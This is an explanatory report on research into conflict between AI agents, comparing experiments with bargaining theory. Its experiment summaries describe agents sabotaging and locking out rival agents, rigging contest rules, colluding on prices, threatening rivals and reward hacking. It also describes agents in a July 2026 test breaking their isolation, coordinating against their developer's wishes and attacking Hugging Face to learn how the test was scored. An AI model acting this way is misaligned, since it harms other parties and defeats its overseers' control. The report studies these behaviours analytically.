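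Theorists can leave theory more easily because mathematical ability is also useful in experimental work. Mathematics made up just 7 percent of the score MATS used to screen applicants for empirical work in summer 2026. Yet it was the strongest predictor of which applicants interpretability mentors ranked, according to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. An applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked, after adjusting for other skills. Those mentors ranked only 41 people, so the estimate is rough. But a student good enough to prove the bargaining theorem would probably be a strong candidate for interpretability research, where there are many more mentors and a project is more likely to produce something within ten weeks.

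## What have experiments with language models shown about conflict between AI systems?

In experiments, language-model agents with incompatible instructions have sabotaged each other's work, and how often these fights ended in a truce varied greatly between models. Theorists could explain why such fights start, but they couldn't have predicted how often each model would reach a truce. This is the best evidence for the merit account. But many of the best-known experiments on interacting models aren't about conflict, and some of their results shrink or reverse when researchers use a new model or add a few sentences to the prompt.

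### Three agents and one program

The closest test of AI conflict so far is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

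With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's software and disguised their own. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent shut the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up or when all three agreed to a truce, and some never ended. With Mythos 5, a recent and very capable model, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all.

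This fits the definition of AI conflict fairly well. The agents' goals clashed, fighting wasted their effort, and they could have stopped to ask a human which language to use. It isn't certain that every agent would have preferred to ask, because the agents had instructions rather than payoffs.

Fearon's explanations for war describe these fights quite well. The agents lacked crucial information, because none of them knew that the others were also following orders. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked this out, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. The stake was also indivisible, since the program could end up in only one language. Clifton thought that countries in this position could draw lots. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents found a similar solution, holding a performance contest between the three versions, after which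 the losers gave up the program. But the agent working in Rust privately looked for contest rules that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. This is a mild form of the problem in Clifton's sketch, where agents disagree about what counts as fair.

The 98 percent figure could not have come from theory. It depends on how readily a model considers that its rival may have different orders, which researchers have to measure.

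The number is also unstable, having changed completely within a few model generations. It misses some bad behaviour too, because Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and outside a test the lockout could do its damage before the truce. Anthropic tested only its own models, each against copies of itself. Copies may guess each other's thinking more easily, so Mythos 5 might do worse against another company's model. However, Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, so the problem isn't purely an artefact of the design.

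### Bargaining without threats

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading game. The game has two, three or four colours of chip, and each of the three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for each of the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, each blue chip that moves from the first to the second creates 70 cents of value, which they can share by trading green chips in return. The players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all.

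The 216 human participants played 144 games and kept their winnings from one of their two games. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, which track the values other players might have and rule out those that don't fit the trades those players accept or refuse. Players in each game were all of the same kind.

The Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o captured 62 percent and people 59 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 percent across the versions of the game. Despite their similar results, GPT-4o and people bargained very differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same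 model usually accepted.

A theorist would have expected everyone to fall short of 100 percent of the available gains, because a well-known theorem holds that when values are private, no bargaining procedure can both guarantee every available gain and make honesty each player's best policy. The theorem does not predict that language models would be so generous. Their generosity matters for conflict because a more aggressive opponent could exploit it.

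The greediest agents did best, which is not very surprising given how the Bayesian agents trade. They accept any trade that leaves them immediately better off and expect others to do the same, which is correct when the others are copies of them. People might refuse the same offers as unfair, but Qian and colleagues didn't run mixed groups.

The game also leaves out most of what makes conflict dangerous. Players can't threaten or damage each other, and a refused offer wastes a turn, so the game resembles Chicken without the −10 payoff when neither player swerves.

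The result doesn't seem to depend on careless prompting, since a more elaborate prompt that made the models compare several offers before choosing one didn't help much. But both models date from May 2024 and were badly out of date by the time the paper appeared at a conference in March 2026. Qian and colleagues also tried two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and found that neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

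### A separate agent for each user

An earlier line of experiments began in 2024 with GovSim, in which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether a society of language-model agents would use a shared resource sustainably. CoopEval and DPBench followed in 2026. CoopEval tests mechanisms that might sustain cooperation in social dilemmas, and DPBench looks at when agents sharing resources become deadlocked. Vincent Conitzer, whose game theory lab received CAIF's largest theory grant, co-wrote CoopEval, so at least one prominent theorist now also does this kind of experiment.

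Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, object that these studies score points in a game and don't resemble a situation where each agent works for a different person. They built 77 scenarios in which users share a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They then compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can exchange messages. The study covers up to five models from three developers. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome:

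| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Part of the gap in these scores may come from agents faithfully serving their users. With a limited computing budget, a coordinator can raise the total by dropping the least important user's jobs, which that user's agent has no reason to accept. The scores therefore don't show that the agents missed a deal that all of them would have preferred.

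Much of the rest had little to do with clashing interests. In the group orders and bookings, a user's request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of the team episodes with a completed order, but that agent had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran the episodes without the rule.

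Another problem with the computing budget was that many agents never acted at all, and more of them stayed idle as the group grew. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82 percent in groups of four to 25 percent in groups of sixteen. The textbook model of a shared resource predicts instead that everyone will take too much.

Some behaviour looked like conflict. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so an experimenter who looked only at the total score would have counted the interference as an improvement.

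Paliskara and colleagues told each agent in the clinic to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from a patient's relatives, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent and the Sonnet 5 team's from 65 to 92 percent. Both teams overtook their coordinators, which scored 84 and 74 percent without the extra instructions. Much of the original gap in the clinic therefore came from how the agents understood their job. The result doesn't prove that teams are better, since the same instructions might have helped the coordinators too.

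### Copies that make the same choice

Agents running on the same model often don't choose independently of each other, although game theorists usually assume that players do. This may be the most useful thing the experiments have added to the theory.

In the randomised equilibrium of the game of Chicken from the start of this report, each agent demands one time in ten. If the agents choose independently, they collide one time in a hundred, and each expects a payoff of −0.1. If they are instead copies with the same prompt, and whatever leads one to demand always leads the other to demand too, they collide one time in ten. Each then expects −1, ten times the loss, even though each still demands only one time in ten.

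*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine agents. Each agent decided whether to send a request to an option called A, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. In one condition all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same complete set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. Groups running on Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 5.12 jobs on average with a common number and 7.25 with different ones. Almost the same number of requests went to A in the two conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the difference.

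A theorist could have predicted that identical agents who need to act differently would benefit from something to tell them apart, but the effect depended on the model. Gemini responded much as Sol did, while agents running on Haiku chose A in every condition.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so this wasn't an equilibrium and couldn't have occurred in a model with rational drivers.

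Either prompt would have seemed reasonable on its own, but they would have led to quite different conclusions about how well GPT agents share roads. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but they didn't all settle on one road. Ezaki and colleagues also tested groups that included people. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

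Similar agents can also agree too easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices through a public list. Standard theory predicts that such sellers will undercut each other down to cost if they compete only once. If they expect to keep competing, the theory allows almost any price, including a collusive one, so the experiment was informative. But similarity doesn't reliably produce cooperation. Anthropic also reported that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which hurt them all.

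### Teams with a shared goal, and competing sellers

Two other well-known studies are often relevant to multi-agent safety but provide little evidence about conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that all work towards the same goal. They built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a group of agents can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model.

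In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each patient discharged, the average cost was at least $1,445. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

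When Mythos Preview agents worked as a team of one manager and eight coders, the program they wrote caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a program written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, so the more capable models had larger gaps on this task. That pattern didn't hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The two scores measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable across tasks.

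The explanation for the sepsis result held up better. Agents in teams tested the whole program and fixed the harm they found less often than single agents did, and these differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Putting one agent in charge of safety and circulating a written safety specification brought teams to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, this explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

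Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao had already analysed diffusion of responsibility mathematically in 2025 and reached a similar conclusion, that giving one agent authority over the outcome could prevent it. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say the theory doesn't predict their results. They measured whether agents that would act when alone fail to act in a team, while the theory concerns who is to blame when several agents could each have prevented a harm.

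In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. Two small models, with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model produced two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions.

After training, the rate of disinformation in one model's social media posts rose 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The other model's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent under the same training. Still, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, so the overall increase seems fairly well supported for these two models. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

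Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would have predicted the general pattern, because the training rewarded winning over the audience but not accuracy. It wouldn't have predicted which language model would become more honest in one of the settings. The study is about competition, but no agent responded to a rival, made a threat or failed to reach a deal. Both versions came from the same model, and any harm was to the audience. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training changes a single model than about conflict between AI systems.

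### Can training make a model spiteful?

The best-known experiments from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are also about single models. One is the insecure-code finding described earlier, which researchers call emergent misalignment. CLR also lists studies in which researchers produced misaligned behaviour by training models to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks, or even on aesthetic preferences. Game theory would not have suggested that these kinds of training could cause misalignment.

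In response, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) helped develop a technique called inoculation prompting. Researchers include an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The trait then appears less often. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found that this prevents reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and the broader misalignment that can follow from it.

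This success needs some qualification. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2026, raises the concern that a model may learn to link everything in its training to the prompt it saw there, so a trait might fade simply because the prompt has changed. CLR deserves credit for publishing this about its own technique.

The experiment closest to conflict tests whether training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes a model spiteful in general. Suppose that two players divide 10 points and the agent gets *x*. If it also loses λ points of satisfaction for every point the other player receives, its total is *x* − λ(10 − *x*), which equals (1 + λ)*x* − 10λ. This total is highest when *x* is highest, however large λ is. A mildly selfish agent and an extremely spiteful one will therefore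 make the same choices, and the training reward cannot distinguish them, so it takes an experiment to find out how spiteful the trained model is. In a mixed-motive game such as Chicken, the two agents might behave very differently, because a sufficiently spiteful agent prefers a collision to yielding.

In theory, training could make models spiteful or not, so only experiments on trained models can show whether it does. CLR did this research but hadn't published the results by the time of its 2025 review. Its published findings show that unwanted traits can spread from narrow training, but they don't show this for spite.

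### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of language-model agents interacting without permission happened during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test in July 2026 and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

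These were test runs rather than work for customers, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of its monitoring. But nobody had designed the interaction, so it was more natural than those in the experiments above. The evidence is also limited because three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

The agents divided up the work and developed conventions for pausing or stopping each other's projects. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. METR mentions that coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts, but the agents mostly cooperated, against the wishes of the company running them. The incident is therefore very important for multi-agent safety but only indirectly relevant to AI conflict.

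Simple economic theory would have predicted free-riding. When one agent bears the burden of an experiment and all agents get the results, each does best by leaving the experiment to another. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists the agents' willingness to help each other among five things she had not expected. Factors other than altruism could explain this willingness. Many agents believed they could no longer pass their own task honestly, so they had little to lose by helping others. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to take orders from other agents contributed.

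Conceptual work deserves credit for anticipating this general kind of danger. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes for CAIF that "None of this was unanticipated". He cites a warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has, and another report that warned of rogue swarms. But these warnings didn't give even a well-informed reader a good picture of the event. Before the investigation, Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that someone had set up a test with several agents.

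Researchers who ran earlier experiments had not anticipated it much better. Shen and colleagues had shown that teams can be less aligned than their members, but they had assembled the teams themselves and hadn't tested whether isolated agents would look for one another.

### How far the results carry over

CAIF and its partners put better testbeds first in their 2026 funding call, in effect admitting that the existing games aren't good enough. Anderson adds that AI companies barely test for multi-agent behaviour before releasing a model. The main exception he mentions is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

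Anderson also cites a laboratory study by Papadopoulos and colleagues on how misaligned ideas spread from agent to agent. The study found the risk easy to reduce with current methods, but in July such ideas had spread through hundreds of agents. Anderson suggests the study's result may show how hard it is to simulate realistic spread.

Realistic experiments are expensive. Running every arrangement once in most of the *Worse Together* scenarios takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and Paliskara and colleagues say that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. Experiments are therefore not always the easy option. A matrix game with two chatbots is cheap, but an experiment that could show a company how its agents will treat a competitor's may be too expensive for a small charity.

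Even realistic measurements can quickly become outdated. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic added training to make it resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left the relevant training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anyone who had measured how often Claude makes threats would have had to measure it again, but they would have learned something lasting about what can cause threats.

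Results with a clear mechanism behind them probably depend least on which model was tested. For example, agents that don't know each other's orders can mistake another agent's obedience to its orders for hostility, and copies of one model that see the same prompt can all make the same bad choice. The second problem should persist as long as companies run many copies of one model, even if the next model is much better at making peace.

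## What can theory settle that experiments cannot, and what is lost when nobody works on it?

A proof can show that a way of bargaining helps every party whenever the agents meet certain conditions, even if nobody has built those agents yet. Experiments cover only the agents somebody tested, but they can show whether a particular model seems to meet the conditions. Most of the harm from neglecting theory is still conjecture, though a few harms are already visible.

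### Two countries and a desert

A good example is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a delegate, Alice or Bob, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A delegate can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or refrain. These are the payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

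| | Bob: army, demand | Bob: army, refrain | Bob: no army, demand | Bob: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: no army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each delegate does better with an army whatever the other delegate does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left, which are much like the game of Chicken. If both delegates demand the desert, the countries fight a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the countries have no idea how likely such a war is.

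The countries can still improve on it by changing their instructions. Each tells its delegate not to raise an army. Each also rewards its delegate as if a clash between two unarmed demands were as bad as a war, so the delegate gets −3 when the country gets 1. The delegates then face the same payoffs as in the top left of the table.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. Delegates never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and taking such options away doesn't change how they play. They also play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. So if Alice would have demanded the desert with an army, she now demands it without one. The table shows what happens to the countries in each case:

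| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain when their delegates clash. The argument doesn't depend on how often that happens. If each delegate would have demanded one time in four, as in the randomised equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in 16 and each country's expected payoff would have been 0.75. With the new instructions, it is 1.

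A country could try to cheat by sending an army. Each country therefore tells its delegate to follow the new rules only if the other country has given matching instructions, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A country that cheats then faces an armed demand and can get at most 0. Since no outcome under the new instructions gives either country less than 0, neither gains by cheating.

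### What an experiment could add

An experimenter could run two language models a few thousand times with both sets of instructions and might well find that the new instructions prevent war. That finding would be useful, but it would apply only to those models. The proof covers every pair of delegates that meets the two assumptions, however aggressive they are, including people, current models and systems that don't exist yet. No experiment on current models could establish a result that general.

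An experiment could test the second assumption by describing the same payoffs to a model twice, once mentioning armies and once not, and comparing how often it demands the desert. There is some reason to doubt that current models would demand it equally often. In the road experiment described in the previous section, adding one sentence greatly changed which road GPT agents took, although that sentence contained a warning and didn't merely rename the options.

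The improvement is only safe if Bob treats a harmless clash as though he really lost 3. Suppose instead that he works out that nobody will really fight and demands the desert every time, while Alice still demands it one time in four. Aliceland then gets 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.25, compared with the 0.75 it would have expected with armies.

Oesterheld and Conitzer at least show that the two assumptions are consistent, by describing delegates who satisfy both. These delegates share a rule book with one page for each type of game. They cross out the options that are always worse, find the page for the game that remains, and follow it. But Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that context can affect how people play. Two people who need to coordinate often pick whichever option has the most obvious name, and the second assumption would fail for them unless the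 theorist counted the names as part of the game.

Given the proof, an AI company would have to check whether each new model treats equivalent games alike, rather than predict how its future systems will bargain. Experimenters are well placed to work on this much narrower question, although the usual doubts about external validity would remain.

### Programs that read each other

The countries' matching instructions are an example of a program equilibrium, an idea the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004 for games in which players submit programs that can read one another's code.

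Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Normally each player does better by defecting, so both end up with 2. Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. They both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

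Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, which Oesterheld and Conitzer restate in the journal version of their paper. Programs of this kind can support any achievable payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. In the desert game that amount is 0. So there is a program equilibrium in which Aliceland takes the desert, another in which Bobbesia takes it, and others in which they share it.

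This generality is also a weakness, because a theory that allows nearly every outcome predicts very little. Two agents can also each submit a program that is good in its own equilibrium and still end up in conflict because the equilibria differ.

Exact copying is also fragile, because an extra blank line in one program is enough to make the players defect again. In 2018, Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, with a 1 percent chance at each level that the chain stops with cooperation. The chain is about 100 levels deep on average and always ends in cooperation. A program that always defects gains almost nothing against this program, which cooperates with it only 1 percent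 of the time, giving it an average payoff of 2.02.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), study which outcomes programs can support if they use one another's code only by running it. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs. Without a shared source they can't support that full range, but some can still support outcomes that Oesterheld's program can't. This is useful because agents from different companies won't have identical code. But the result assumes that each agent can run the other, and a company might be very reluctant to let a competitor's agent do that.

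### Agreeing without agreeing on a forecast

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are partly a response to the problem of too many equilibria. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will choose "unsolved and probably unsolvable". They ask how a friend should decide which game two players will play. To choose between Chicken and a certain $5 for each player, the friend has to forecast how they would play Chicken. The friend can choose without a forecast if the alternative is a version of Chicken with the same incentives and higher payoffs throughout, because that version is better for both players whichever equilibrium they would have chosen.

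The desert scheme is hard to implement because each side must be sure the other's delegate really dislikes a harmless outcome. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that rely only on promises others can check afterwards. In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one country sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10.

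If both countries expect to get nearly 5, they can't agree on any single outcome, because the best available total is 7. But they can agree to play a "token game" first. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on paper, they reveal their answers together, and they then do what they promised in advance for that pair of answers. By using options that neither would have chosen alone, such as letting one of them claim the whole seaway, they can turn a payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and joint control is worth 3.2. The incentives are the same as before, so each country should write down the choice it would have made at sea.

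The 2025 version contains a small error. It gives −5.5 for the case where both write "navy", but the rule gives −4, which the countries could get from an even chance of war or joint control. A reader can find and fix this by hand in a minute. It would take much longer to find a comparable mistake in an experiment with thousands of model transcripts.

Theorists can also show that something is impossible. In the game of Chicken from the start of this report, the agent that demands alone gets 1 and the other gets −1. No arrangement can give either agent more in that outcome without giving the other less, so a token game must leave both payoffs unchanged. The same is true when the roles are reversed, so 1 and −1 are both fixed for each agent. A token game may only change an agent's payoffs by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant. If that leaves 1 and −1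 unchanged, it also leaves −10 unchanged, so the collision stays as bad as it was. An experimenter could try token games on language models for years without learning that none of them can be an SPI for this game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way round this by bringing in an outsider. In Chicken, the agents could agree that if both demand in the token game, they will split the prize evenly instead of carrying out their threats, and each will pay the outsider 10. Demanding is therefore as risky as before. The outsider pays the agents in advance for the right to this money. If the outsider thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of collecting 20, the right is worth 0.2, or 0.1 to each agent. This raises all of an agent's payoffs by 0.1, so its expected payoff from the randomised equilibrium rises from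 −0.1 to 0, the same as from an even split.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that such deals exist for nearly every game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. However, the two agents could sell the right and then secretly agree never to demand at the same time, so the outsider has to trust them or be able to detect collusion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on randomly generated games and found improvements much more often than with earlier methods, especially when players could pay one another. Because this experiment used games rather than language models, its results won't be out of date when the next model appears.

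### Is equilibrium the right idea?

Some of the most serious criticism of this theory comes from a theorist, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), he argues that researchers shouldn't assume that AI bargainers will reach an equilibrium at all. To reach one, each agent has to be right, at least in effect, about what the others will do, and he thinks AI bargainers could have a good reason to stay ignorant.

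Suppose B can look at A's program before choosing its own. A may expect this and add a clause that demands more from anyone who looks, because an agent that looks first is probably willing to give way. In Chicken, B would then avoid a collision by looking and giving way, but it would get only −1. If B commits without looking, it gets 1 when A yields and −10 when A doesn't, so committing is better if B thinks the chance that A will yield is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. If both agents are 90 percent sure that the other will yield, both commit and collide.

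B could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But A can demand more from those programs too. Advanced agents might also reason so similarly that they reach the same answer without communicating. DiGiovanni doubts this is guaranteed, because two agents with the same theory of how to make decisions can still notice different evidence or make different approximations.

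He would rather ask what AI bargainers are likely to believe about each other, and why. He admits this is hard, but says relying on equilibrium because it is tractable would be "looking under the streetlight".

DiGiovanni considers three replies. The first is that rational agents learn what to expect from one another's past behaviour, and some theorems support this. He answers that past behaviour is a poor guide to a confrontation with much higher stakes and fewer rules. This seems right for a single great crisis but less convincing for agents that trade with each other thousands of times a day. The second is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by asking what it would do in their place, but he thinks this would only work among agents that reason in much the same way. The third is that real agents do behave as equilibrium theory predicts. People often don't, and the GPT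 agents that crowded onto one road didn't either, although we can't infer much from either group about far more capable systems.

Equilibrium remains useful for checking a proposed rule, even if it predicts behavior badly. If Bobbesia could gain by ignoring the new instructions in the desert game, there would be little point in proposing them. SPIs also depend on equilibrium less than most bargaining theory does. The proof that neither country loses doesn't assume that Alice and Bob reach an equilibrium, but the argument that the countries would agree to the scheme does use equilibrium, and this is the part that DiGiovanni's criticism could undermine.

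### Assumptions that real systems break

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), assumes two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information. CLR says that none of these simplifications is trivial. It doesn't expect imperfect credibility or private information to change much for interventions like SPIs, but it hasn't yet shown this.

Anthropic's experiment with three copies of Claude, described in the previous section, breaks all three assumptions. It had three agents, who couldn't make binding commitments and didn't know that the others were following orders. Even so, almost all the episodes with the newest model ended in a truce. A theorist trying to help with that conflict would have done better to start from mutual ignorance than from SPIs. But most theorists in this field are preparing for agents that can make binding commitments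 and inspect each other's commitments, and nobody can experiment on such agents yet.

The theory also has gaps. Suppose the desert game had another unarmed option that let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both delegates chose it. Aliceland would prefer an SPI based on that option and Bobbesia would prefer the original one, so they would have a new bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever SPI the other proposes, since all the good ones remove the war. This is reasonable advice for a country that mainly fears war, but two countries that each want the better deal may still fail to agree.

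*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) goes further with programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, it proposes outcomes that would be better for everyone than the conflict, and accepts one if the other side has proposed it too. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent individually prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The hard part is justifying those assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain more aggressively against it because it uses a safe Pareto improvement.

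Another gap, which Oesterheld has pointed out, is that the proof doesn't show that the SPI beats every alternative, so it doesn't fully explain why a country would choose the SPI. The desert scheme is better than letting the same delegates play the original game, but Aliceland might do better still by announcing early that it will send its army no matter what.

Hardly anyone has used these results, which a practical critic might hold against them. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was still planning to write a pitch to explain safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to AI companies. The historical precedents for SPIs are customs such as single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies. The lack of adoption would be strong evidence against a technique meant for today's chatbots. It is weaker evidence against one meant for agents that can make commitments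 current systems can't, but it also means that no one has found out whether the idea works when engineers try to implement it.

### Which commitments should AI systems avoid?

Two AI systems that can bind their successors could get into a commitment race and lock in incompatible demands. Each could promise to back down if this happens, but CLR points out that doing so may encourage the other to demand more.

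A company could also rule out an SPI by accident. In one kind of SPI, an agent builds a successor with a surrogate goal, an additional, harmless thing that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. An enemy then has a reason to threaten the harmless thing, and little is lost if it carries out the threat. But if developers follow the sensible safety rule of forbidding their system to change its values without human approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency where no human could respond. CLR suggests an exception for such cases and thinks it would add very little risk. Most safety teams would want a much longer argument before they allowed this exception.

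Surrogate goals may only work if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. CLR lists this as an open question. If it is true, a company that waits until its systems can bargain could be too late; otherwise, there is much less hurry.

Experiments are a poor substitute for theory for studying binding commitments. An experimenter can tell a model in a prompt that its promises are binding, but this only shows how the model behaves when it reads such a prompt. If nobody works on the theory, companies may have no advice to draw on when binding commitments become possible. This loss is conjectural, because no developer is known to have locked in a harmful bargaining commitment.

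### When could promoting SPIs backfire?

An agent that knows conflict will do little damage may demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. CLR has two candidate rules to prevent this. Under the weaker rule, an agent's demand can't depend on whether its counterpart joins the SPI. The stricter rule also requires the demand to be what the agent would have chosen if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. CLR doesn't yet know whether the stricter rule is necessary.

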